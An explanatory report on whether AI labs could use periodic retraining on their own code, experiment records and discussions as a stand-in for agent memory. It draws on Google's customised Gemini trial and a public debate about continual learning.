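# Retraining AI models on a lab's own code and research records as a substitute for memory

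## What retraining on a lab's own records would involve

Retraining on a lab's own records is a proposed way to give an AI model knowledge of the organisation that uses it. A lab here means a company that develops large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its staff produce a lot of text as they work, including code, comments on each other's code, the settings and results of experiments, and long arguments in chat channels. The lab would regularly train its models on that text, so each new version would start with some knowledge of what the lab had done up to then.

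The idea matters more now that labs use AI agents throughout their research and the agents do a good part of the work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Unlike a person, an agent that spends a day on a hard problem retains nothing about it the next week unless somebody arranges for it to.

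### Weights and context

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. Training sets the weights, and using the model afterward does not change them. Anything else the model uses has to be in its context, the text it can read while it works on a task. This includes the instructions, the files it has opened, the output of the commands it has run, and its own reasoning so far. The context has a limited size and is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it elsewhere.

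In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a lab is training a new model on a cluster of several thousand chips. One chip fails, the run restarts from its last saved state, and soon afterwards the model's prediction error drops sharply. The researcher is suspicious of the drop and asks an agent to investigate. After five hours, the agent finds that the restart sends the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, back to the beginning of a file. The model is therefore reading text it has already seen, which it predicts better than new text. The agent adds a setting to the project's launch script, a colleague approves the change, and the session ends. Two weeks later, another team with its own launch script sees the same drop. Its agent has the same weights as the first, which contain nothing about the data loader, and nobody has put the finding into its context, so it spends another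 five hours tracing the cause.

The setting is realistic. OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a test built on the company's own past problems, including anomalous training metrics and subtle bugs, which the model has to diagnose from the code and the files the runs left behind. The agent starts blank because of how these systems work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of experts on automated AI research, explains that a system can use what was in its training data or what someone supplies for the task, but cannot accumulate information or skills over time. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

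The easy remedy is to write things down. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes an agent that kept a progress file as a sort of lab notebook over several days of work on cosmology software. The file should include failed approaches and why they failed, because otherwise later sessions repeat them. A typical entry would record that one numerical solver failed on a set of equations and name its replacement. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives agents a directory of such files that persists between sessions. The company also writes "runbooks" for its agents, which start from a symptom, according to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*. A runbook on sudden drops in error after a restart would have saved the second team most of its five hours.

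All of these work through the context and leave the weights unchanged, as does retrieval, which searches a store of documents and puts the relevant ones into the context. Somebody or something still has to find the right note when it is needed, and *Cortex* (2026) points out that a search can miss knowledge whose relevance is not apparent from the query. For example, the second team's agent might search for "loss drop" when the note is about a data loader.

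An agent doesn't have to search for knowledge in its weights, so that knowledge can shape its first guess about the cause before anyone thinks to look for a document. But knowledge in the weights is much harder to manage than a written note. *Panini* (2026) notes that weights offer no built-in way to trace a piece of knowledge to its source or to retract it. If the lab permanently fixes the data loader, an engineer can delete the note about the old workaround in a minute, but a model trained on that workaround may keep recommending it until further training overrides it.

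Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means adding new knowledge after the initial training without losing the old. Some use the term more broadly. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines it for language models as competence that increases over time, whether or not the weights change, so a well-kept file of notes would count. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after their training is finished. Periodic retraining is a cruder version of this, because the weights stay fixed while the agents work and then change all at once when a new version arrives.

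### The stages of training

Labs train a model in stages, and they could add their own records at several points.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) that the model gives to each token given the tokens before it. The average of −log P over all the tokens is the text's log-perplexity, which measures the model's average error, so lower is better.

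Continued pretraining takes a model that has finished pretraining and trains it in the same way on new text. For a lab, the obvious way to begin is to continue training its existing model on the company's files. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new and different data. A common precaution is replay, mixing some of the original training data into the new data.

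Mid-training also uses chosen data, but the lab adds it near the end of pretraining, before the model learns to follow instructions. The lab goes back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at that point, and trains a new version from it.

Post-training covers the later stages of training that make a model useful for tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

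Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can change all the weights or very few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### The steps of the loop

The retraining loop is the repeated cycle of collecting a lab's records, training a model on them, testing it and putting it to work, which produces new records. Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail how the company trained a version of its Gemini model on its internal engineering records. A research lab could copy much of this process, but not all of it.

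They collected six kinds of record:

- code changes, with the reviews that led to them
- internal documentation, design documents and a question-and-answer site
- bugs, broken builds and failed tests, with their fixes
- the code itself
- production logs and performance data
- timelines of engineers' activity, such as the searches they ran and the documents they opened

An AI lab has most of these, and would add the configuration of each experiment, the measured results, and the discussions in which people decided what the results meant. OpenAI, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Google's records come mainly from building and running. Deciding and analysing are probably recorded mostly in conversations, which are collected less reliably. Anthropic's *Turning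 conversation into knowledge*, about using agents at the messaging company Slack, warns that agents can't see decisions made in private threads and that those decisions stay lost to the organisation.

Next the lab has to remove duplicates, outdated pages and anything it does not want every user of the model to see, and put the remaining records into a form the model can learn from. Kini and colleagues left documents and logs as running text. They judged plain next-token prediction too blunt for much of the rest, and turned those records into small exercises. A review comment becomes three items: the original code, the comment, and the code after its author addressed the comment. The model reads the first two, and training counts only its errors in predicting the edit, P(edit | original code, comment). Repairs to broken builds need no human labelling, because Google's code editor logs snapshots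 as an engineer types. If the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5, the error message at snapshot 2 becomes the question, and the difference between the two snapshots, which is the fix, becomes the answer. For code completion, the exercise is to restore a missing middle section from the text on either side.

The data-loader fix would make a good training example because the records include a launch script, a description of the fault and the small edit that fixed it. A failed experiment would work less well. The software case is a poor guide to research here, because software can check whether a build passes, but someone has to judge whether a new training method failed because the idea was bad or because the settings were wrong. The training example can be no better than the explanation written down at the time.

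Kini and colleagues assembled a mixture of about a trillion tokens and added it through mid-training, with one version for a fast model and another for a more capable one. They chose the proportions by first testing different mixtures on smaller models. In a mixture they give only as an illustration, documentation and questions and answers make up 5 per cent, code 25 per cent, and activity timelines 23 per cent. They did not use LoRA because they considered its small number of added parameters insufficient for a corpus of that size. They describe the results of retrieval as mixed but do not report a measured comparison between retrieval and their method.

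At this point the model can continue an internal document, but it is not yet a good assistant. Google put it through Gemini's usual post-training with internal examples added. Some came from logs of engineers asking for changes to their code, which included the model's attempt and whether the engineer accepted, rejected or rewrote it. Others came from the company's internal chatbots. Because the records go in before post-training, a lab using this method has to repeat post-training every time it retrains the model on its records.

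Testing starts while training is still running. Kini and colleagues scored intermediate checkpoints on real tasks such as repairing builds, writing tests and answering questions about code. They compared the output with what the engineer had actually done, had another model grade it, and ran the code where possible. A research lab could also measure log-perplexity on records written after the training data ends, though a model may predict the lab's prose well and still be of little help with its problems. As with any new model, the lab would also need to check for lost abilities and unsafe behaviour. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, observes that many existing methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single base model that does not change. The retraining loop meets that assumption within each round, but the lab has to repeat the tests every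 round.

After deployment, people use the new model in editors, chat tools and agents, and records of those sessions become training data for the next round. Training on these records would be less familiar to a lab. Kini and colleagues consider only records of human work and exclude data that agents generate. At a lab where agents do three days of work for every day of human work, much of the new data would come from earlier versions of the model and include their mistakes. The lab would also have to choose a starting point for each round. It could continue from the last round's weights, which risks a little more forgetting each time, or return to a general checkpoint and train on the whole collection again, which costs more.

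### A shared memory, or one worker's learning

If retraining works and is repeated every three months, it gives the lab's agents a regularly updated shared memory. Every agent starts work with some knowledge of the data-loader fault, the names of internal tools, and the approaches other teams have already abandoned. Most organisations would welcome this, since their human staff lack such shared knowledge too. The memory can also be stored outside the model's weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reads past agent sessions, picks out recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares, and rewrites a common store of notes.

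A quarterly update would come too late to help an agent use what it learns during a short project. A researcher who tries forty variants of a training method over two weeks chooses the thirtieth based on the first twenty-nine. An agent doing the same work would have only its context and notes, and some of what a researcher learns may be hard to write down. Lampinen gives the example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better. Lampinen's essay identifies this cumulative learning as the greatest weakness of current language models.

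Retraining more often would narrow the gap. A footnote in the essay *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical extreme in which, every hour, a copy of the model is trained on the lessons of the past hour and then replaces the original. According to the essay, this is probably not feasible at present, because a day's or even a month's record of one job is very little data to train on. Research has not settled the question, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes very small updates, with few training steps and little computing power, as important but underexplored.

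Whether retraining could stand in for memory therefore depends partly on how much of the record becomes knowledge that an agent can use. A model might learn to write the corrected launch script and still not connect a sudden drop in error with the data loader. It also depends on what the training damages, and on how often a lab can collect data, train, test and deploy, which determines whether the second team's agent learns of the fault in two weeks or in six months. The last factor is how much the missing knowledge was holding agents back. Even an imperfect shared memory would help a great deal if agents lose most of their time to rediscovering what the lab already knows, but a model that knew every old bug in the cluster might be hardly any better at research if its main weakness is choosing which experiment to run.

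## Three views: retraining is enough, falls short, or is not needed

Much of the public argument over AI and memory goes back to a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce it. He wrote that the models stayed mediocre at this work because nothing he taught them lasted beyond the session, and he expected this to hold AI back for years. Some who replied thought that repeating ordinary training often enough would fix most of his complaints. Others thought that a model could get whatever it needed by reading, without new training.

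Hardly any of the people in this debate had a lab's own records in mind. Patel wrote about video editors, and his critics wrote about law firms and company phone lines. A lab is an unusual employer because it owns the model, can train it whenever it likes, and does most of its work in text and code. Some objections that are serious for a podcast matter little to a lab for these reasons. A few are more serious for a lab, because a research decision takes much longer to judge than a video clip.

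### The case that retraining goes most of the way

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment under Patel's essay. In his account, people learn a job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or their own judgment, and adjusting. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights in roughly the same way. Greenblatt thinks it works less well than human learning because models are worse at self-verification, which means judging their own work correctly even when training rewards work that merely looks good, and because they learn less from each example (lower sample efficiency). He regards both as differences of degree and thinks both are improving.

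Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks, and that the AI could probably run the training itself. Nobody had packaged this as an easy-to-use feature. For picking clips to post online, for example, an agent could collect the transcripts of past episodes and the clips Patel chose, train a copy of the model to make the same choices, and continue training it on which of its new suggestions he accepts. Kini and colleagues trained Google's coding model partly on similar feedback from engineers.

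A lab would have a harder time with research decisions, because a team that abandons a line of experiments may never learn whether that was the right choice, whereas Patel knows within minutes whether he likes a clip. With so little outside feedback, the model would have to judge its own work, which Greenblatt lists among its weaknesses.

Greenblatt thinks a lab can make up for models learning less efficiently than people by using more computing power, practice environments and far more data than any person sees, because every copy of a model can use what was learned once. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, over three thousand times as many. If a lab could match the best human sample efficiency with as little computation as the brain uses, it would already have enough hardware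 for vastly superhuman systems. He guesses that AI will fully automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning on the job. If so, repeated retraining, though inefficient, might be good enough for AI research, the job a lab cares about most.

A comment under the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* suggests doing such training in layers. A legal AI company would fine-tune a general model for legal work, and then again for the law of each country. A large law firm would train that model further for its own needs, and its departments might do the same. Each layer would only have to teach the model enough that retrieval and a long context could supply the rest. In a lab, the layers might be AI research in general, then the lab's code and past experiments, then the work of a single team, such as the one that runs the training cluster.

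Another commenter there proposes moving skills into the general model over time. A company fine-tunes its own copy on data for the skills it needs. The developer then filters sensitive material out of that data and trains the next general model on the rest. The company can then fine-tune the new model on narrower skills, so the catastrophic forgetting it tolerates comes from learning those. The commenter thinks forgetting causes no trouble when a model learns only the skills of one workflow, but has only anecdotal evidence.

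Startups are now building businesses on similar ideas. Writing for Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for customers, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that systems that learn continuously have to move knowledge from the context into the weights. Their reason is that the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token a model reads, grows in step with the text and soon takes up more memory than all the weights. They add that continual learning becomes more demanding as a model becomes more general, so a model that keeps learning has to specialise. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, the founders of Engram say they want to train a team's knowledge into the weights until the model has the knowledge of the company that an employee gains over several years. Baseten and Engram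 both stand to gain if they are right. If O'Neill and Partridge are right about specialisation, a lab might end up with an in-house research model separate from the general model it sells.

Patel himself supplied what may be the best argument for retraining. Unlike human employees, copies of a model could combine what each has learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent fairly quickly without further progress in algorithms. Patel (2025) recounts in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, later suggested to him how this might work. In Millidge's suggestion, which is close to the retraining loop, specialised agents do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model takes it in through batch distillation, which means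 training one model at intervals to reproduce what the others can do.

Patel expects diminishing returns from adding agents. The first thousand doing consulting work would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would meet anything important that all the others had missed. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he added that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set. A lab could avoid that difficulty by running all its agents on the same weights and pooling the records of their sessions. One training run would then cover all their experience, and only one agent would have to find the data-loader fault. Returns would still diminish, since thousands of agents on the same cluster would keep recording the same lessons.

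*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of a lab that trains its model continuously. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional lab called OpenBrain, which frequently updates its research model, Agent-1, with additional data or partial retraining to patch weaknesses. With Agent-2, in January 2027, OpenBrain updates the weights every day, training each version on data that the previous version generated the day before. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three data centres and write synthetic training data, while two more data centres update the weights.

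The scenario gives only limited support to training on a lab's own records. Agent-2 learns mostly from synthetic data, recordings of people whom the company pays to solve long tasks, and reinforcement learning on games, coding challenges and research problems. In a comment under Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described something closer to training on a lab's own records, with weekly and eventually daily fine-tuning runs on a growing share of "on-the-job real world data". He also called this janky and expected something more elegant to replace it within months. In the scenario, the replacement is Agent-3's separate long-term memory, made of numerical vectors, parts of which all of a company's agents can share. Even then, OpenBrain struggles to train research taste, the judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, because feedback is slow and data is scarce.

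A model also may not learn much from a document about something new. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that adding AI researchers' write-ups of each new technique to the next model's training data would help less than one might expect. Today's models understand the transformer, the standard design for language models, because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use it in different ways. A handful of papers would not have the same effect. If only one lab knows a technique, that lab would have to generate similarly varied text itself, which is expensive, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

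Forethought, a research group, expects this to slow AI research without stopping it. One reason is that a lab has full access to the work it wants to automate, so it can watch its own AI fail at research and then produce demonstrations, tests and practice tasks that target those failures. The problem is also probably smaller for a single fact about a data loader than for a new way of training models.

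### The case that retraining is not learning on the job

Patel complained that models don't improve at a job the way people do. He tried to get language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting, and write an essay with him passage by passage, all tasks that should have suited them. He rated the models five out of ten. A person at that level gets better after some general feedback, but with a model he could only keep rewording the instructions. His human editors became very good without anyone designing exercises for them. They noticed small things, thought hard about what the audience responded to, and found better ways to do their daily work.

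The models improved within a session. After Patel had rejected and rewritten the first few paragraphs of a joint essay, the suggestions for the next one became good, but he had to start again when the session ended. Saving a summary was not enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often reverse an optimisation that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

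Patel's best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A student who has never played makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no set of notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to build up in the player. This is an argument against notes, and if anything it supports retraining, which puts experience into the weights.

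He objected that retraining requires somebody to build a practice environment, with results that a computer can check, for every part of the job. He considered whether a smarter model could do this for itself by taking a general remark from its employer, inventing practice problems and training on them. That sounded very hard to him, and he didn't know how well it would carry over to other kinds of task. Greenblatt thinks a model could learn from the remark without practice problems if it could judge its own work and learn more from each correction.

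Patel found a better example in December, at a dinner where a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train for it. Patel thought this missed what makes people useful. The model would learn how macrophages look on that lab's slides, but someone would have to build another training pipeline for each new small task. The tasks also change from day to day, even for the same person, so no fixed set of trained skills covers a whole job.

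He cited as evidence the labs' spending on practice environments that teach AI models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they were not, AI that can do most human work was not close. He granted that it makes sense to teach common tools once during training so that every copy benefits, but he thought people underrated how much of most jobs depends on skills specific to one company. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that models' inability to learn on the job is a major bottleneck.

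AI labs rely on many specialised judgements. For example, an experienced researcher may be able to tell from the shape of an error curve whether a training run will recover, and the signs can depend on the model's design and on the cluster. Building a separate training pipeline for each such judgement would be impractical. In a retraining loop, the lab instead trains on all its records together and doesn't have to list in advance what it hopes the model will learn. But Google still had to design separate exercises for several kinds of record, and a lab would have to design more for error curves.

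Retraining also delays improvement. An agent's weights stay the same until the next round of training, whereas an editor whom Patel corrects does better the next day.

In later essays, Patel kept this conclusion and wrote more about how the missing ability might arrive. In December he expected it to develop gradually, as in-context learning has. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from examples in its context, and labs are still improving that ability. He predicted that some lab would release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In August 2026, Patel still held that AIs could not do whole jobs as well as people if they had to rely on Markdown files, plain text notes that pass from one session to the next. But one system he imagined was a base model that changes every day based on the millions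 of work sessions it carries out.

That is a retraining loop with a very short interval, so Patel and Kokotajlo disagree more about the date than the method. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028.

If Kokotajlo's reason for the earlier date is right, retraining has to serve only until AIs invent something better. He expects progress to speed up so much once AI can do the coding for AI research, and later the rest of it, that methods which seemed due in 2032 arrive years earlier. Patel finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. The comparison seems a little unfair, because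 an AI doesn't have to learn as a child does to run many experiments on learning methods, though it does have to judge the results well.

In September 2026, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what technical problem would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge described a future in which models become extremely good at whatever is in a benchmark or training environment, but the skill doesn't carry over to real work and nobody solves continual learning. He thought this unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed but added that models have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check themselves well enough. He said a new model amazes its users, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Charlie O'Neill, the co-author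 of the Baseten paper, wondered how far current training methods are from the best learner that a chip could run.

Schulman's point is consistent with Greenblatt's about self-verification. Poor self-verification is a problem for retraining too, because agents that can't check their own work can't filter their mistakes out of the next round's training data.

Patel's August essay also raises a practical obstacle. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it is producing many texts at once, over 2,400 by a rough estimate for DeepSeek V3. One person running customised weights alone might get less than a hundredth of the normal output from the same computing power. This would hardly affect a lab with thousands of agents on shared weights. It might affect a lab where every team had its own layer of training, as in the law-firm proposal, unless the layers were small LoRA additions to shared weights.

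Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that Patel had tried too little. He thinks saved memories, LoRA and periodic fine-tuning of the whole system could probably teach a model the preferences Patel complained it never learned. Patel could start each essay session with a set of his earlier rewrites in the context. He could also put the reason for an optimisation in a code comment, where an agent would see it before removing anything, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether that worked yet. Mowshowitz adds that few companies have invested anything close to as much in an AI for a single job as they invest in employees, some of whom take years to produce more than they cost. He cites a model's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two they work.

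### The case that retraining is hardly needed

Some of these suggestions involve no training at all, and Patel seems to have adopted one of them. In an advertisement on the page for the September discussion, he describes an agent that works as a producer for his team. When his editor posts a rough cut, the agent matches Patel's comments to the moments they refer to, consults a file of his preferences, and sends him its best clips to review. The description comes from a sponsor's message, and he still employs editors. But in February 2026 he had rated models seven out of ten at picking clips and said he still gave that task to people.

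In an interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI might not need to learn on the job. He seldom hears users complain that Claude Code doesn't know their codebase or hasn't worked at the company for a year. A new engineer may need six months to understand the code, while the model reads it into its context. Amodei called in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human learning on the job, but pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning, together with the broad knowledge that models get from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't certain, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning, with a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

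Patel objected that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since if reading the code is enough, everything the engineer had to learn on the job was written there. In AI research, some of the necessary knowledge is written down and some may not be. An agent can investigate a faulty data loader by reading its code. When it has to choose the next experiment, it can read the results of the last ten, but it may have no record of a meeting where researchers decided that one of those results was wrong.

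Amodei expected a model doing a video editor's work to look through old interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions, and to ask Patel and his staff questions. An agent in a lab could also ask questions, as long as the people who know the answers still work there and have time.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how notes could serve as memory. After each task, the agent writes two kinds of text. Short memories, such as the language the company prefers or the folder that holds the documentation, go into the context of every later session. Longer documentation stays on disk until an agent looks it up. The author is fairly confident that this can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but admits that it doesn't work very well yet. To write a useful memory, a model has to know what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and predict how that copy will respond to the note.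 Some models also bring up their notes when they aren't relevant.

Labs could train models directly to write and use notes. In the author's untested sketch, one copy of the model does a task and writes notes, and another copy uses them to attempt a second task. Training rewards the model for how well both tasks went and penalizes it for longer notes. About nine in ten of the second tasks would resemble the first. Most of the rest would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes.

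The author also uses invented numbers to estimate how long the space for memories would last. A context of one million tokens has room for 500,000 tokens of memories if the agent keeps the other half free for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each, the space lasts fifty days. By then, a new version of the model might be out that can compress the old memories and perhaps has a longer context. If the agent saves only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts well over a year. The memories only carry local knowledge from one version to the next, and any gain in intelligence comes from the new version.

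Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how many tokens a job involves. A person might read 30,000 tokens in a working day and think the equivalent of 60,000 more, or roughly 35 million tokens in a year. A record of the screen would take far more, since at two images a second and 250 tokens an image, a million tokens cover about half an hour. Most of a lab's work is text, so the smaller estimate is probably the better guide, but 35 million tokens is still many times more than the million-token contexts Epoch AI describes can hold.

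Contexts may not grow that much, and models may not be able to use them if they do. Epoch AI estimated that context length was growing thirtyfold a year, but in February 2026 Patel thought it had hardly changed for about two years, after rising from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, written in early 2026, still took a million tokens as the current size, which fits Patel's impression better. Models can also lose track of what they are doing long before the context is full. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending-machine business and some suddenly go off course and lose large sums. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. Labs have to train models on texts as long as those they will later read, and find room for the KV cache, which O'Neill and Partridge regard as the reason to move knowledge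 into the weights.

Another argument against retraining is that a customised model soon goes out of date. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a company with its own weights would have to train again when a better general model comes out. The commenter who proposed layers of specialisation concedes that this is why few companies customise models, but expects more to do so if progress stalls. Zvi Mowshowitz says much the same. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI.

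This is a good reason for a law firm to wait, but a lab builds the next general model itself. It can add its records while training that model, or repeat the customisation with each release. Public writing already gets into new models in a similar way. In a comment under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the writer who runs Gwern.net advises people to publish their documentation where AI companies will collect it, so that each new model has more of it in its training data. The delay is long, since a leading model in early 2026 had training data only up to May 2025. A lab could add its own records privately and probably faster.

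Skill is the hardest thing to pass on through notes. A commenter under the same essay distinguishes looking something up from being able to do it. The commenter says a model can read the rules of chess and play, but can't reach the level of the best human players by reading roughly as many games as they have seen. The commenter expects the same limit to apply to a theory that a project develops as it goes along, and to know-how that people can't usefully write down. The essay's author replied that Claude can learn a made-up game from rules and examples, and that if it recorded its mistakes, the next copy would play better. That is probably true, but playing better is still well short of playing like a master.

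Retraining might not do much better at this. Most of a lab's files record other people's work, so training on them is more like studying old games than playing. Reinforcement learning would give the model practice, but the lab would then need environments and checkable results, which Patel thinks nobody can build for every task.

Patel accepts that reading can be a fast way to learn a job, but he doesn't think current models learn well enough from what they read. He writes that an AI with human-like abilities could read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes and would be easier to bring in than a new employee.

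### Where they disagree about facts

Some of this is a difference in temperament or in forecasts, but much of it depends on facts that experiments could establish:

- **How much does a model learn from a few documents about something new?** Greenblatt expects computing power and extra data to make up for inefficient learning. Forethought expects the extra data to be expensive.
- **Does training on the records add anything that the same records in the context would not?** Amodei's position suggests that it often adds little, and Engram's founders are betting that it adds a lot.
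- **Will one procedure work for all the records?** If a lab has to design a new exercise for every kind of judgement, Patel's macrophage argument applies to it almost unchanged.
- **Can a lab retrain often enough without damaging the model?** The daily updates in *AI 2027* depend on this.
- **Did anyone write down what experienced researchers know?** Neither training nor reading can recover a reason that nobody recorded.
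- **Do agents fail at research because they don't know the lab, or because their judgement is poor?** Patel puts more weight on missing experience, and Greenblatt and Schulman on judgement.

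## What companies found when they trained models on their own code

Google has come closest to testing the idea. Kini and colleagues trained a model called Gemini for Google on the company's engineering records. Google now uses it in its code editors, its internal chat tools and several large clean-up projects, and has compared it with ordinary Gemini on thousands of engineers. The project covers only part of the retraining loop. Kini and colleagues describe a single round of training, which they aimed at maintaining existing software, so their results are more relevant to a lab's engineering than to its research.

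### The records Google used

Google keeps its code in one repository of billions of lines. Much of that code depends on libraries, storage systems and build tools that exist only inside the company. Their names rarely or never appear in public text, so a model trained on that text has to guess them or look them up.

In Google's illustrative mixture, repairs to bugs, broken builds and failed tests make up 22 per cent of the corpus, reviewed code changes 20 per cent, and logs and performance data 5 per cent. If the real proportions are close to these, about two-fifths of the model's extra training was on examples of code being changed, and only a twentieth was on documentation and answers in which engineers explain things to each other. That suits a company that needs to keep old software running. A research lab would probably want far more explanation in the mixture, because a list of settings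 and a final score don't show why anybody ran the experiment.

A large software company can get many of its training exercises with little extra work. Google's editor logs alone yielded millions of build repairs. Kini and colleagues put compiler errors into the same form as reviewers' comments, so a missing-import error and a colleague's request to handle an empty list are each recorded as a problem followed by the edit that fixed it. Another set of exercises pairs each change that made a program faster or reduced its memory use with the inefficient pattern it removed. An AI lab could collect the same kind of pairs from the engineers who speed up its training runs.

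A finished code change doesn't record the searching and thinking that led to it. For old changes, Google generated plausible steps that the engineer might have taken, such as searches, files opened and reasoning. A later dataset in this style made the model worse at calling tools. The reasoning behind an experiment also often goes unrecorded, so a lab would be tempted to reconstruct it in the same way, but a plausible reconstruction could easily teach the model the wrong reason for a decision.

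Google first continued training a finished Gemini base model, but this damaged the model's general abilities, so the team switched to mid-training and added replay.

### The test on 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either the customised model or ordinary Gemini, without telling them which they had. The developers worked in their usual tools for seven working days and used the models mostly as agents. The larger Pro models accounted for 97 per cent of use, so the test provides little evidence about the fast Flash version.

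| Measure | Change with the customised model |
|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Blocks of generated code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Lines of generated code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted code changes that used the agent | +11 to 14% |
| Accepted code that survived into the final submission | +16.8% |

These are all relative changes, and Kini and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. For example, if developers accepted 60 of every 100 blocks from ordinary Gemini, they would have accepted about 63 from the customised model. If 50 of every 100 accepted lines from ordinary Gemini survived into the final submission, about 58 from the customised model would have.

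Survival rose much more than acceptance did. A likely reason is that code can look right and still use the wrong build rule, which the developer discovers only when compiling it or when a reviewer objects. The developers' experience fits this explanation, since ordinary Gemini needed many more turns to get Google's build rules and imports right. A model can't deduce these rules, because they are arbitrary and specific to the company. Knowledge of the data-loader fault is of the same sort, and the Google result is the best public evidence that training on a company's records makes such knowledge useful in daily work.

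It is less clear whether the training was necessary. Google's build rules are in its repository, where an agent could in principle have read them. Without a measured comparison with retrieval, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the gain would have come from a good search tool or a ten-page guide to the build system. C3 AI, a business software company, has published such a comparison for its own coding test. Its customised model performed better, but the company was arguing for its own product.

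The customised model in the test also learned from two sources, the company's records and engineers' reactions to a model's suggestions. Kini and colleagues don't report a version trained on only one of them, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Training on reactions is a rather direct way to raise the acceptance rate. A lab couldn't expect any gain that came from the reactions if it trained only on its archive of code and experiment reports, and would have to collect its researchers' reactions as well.

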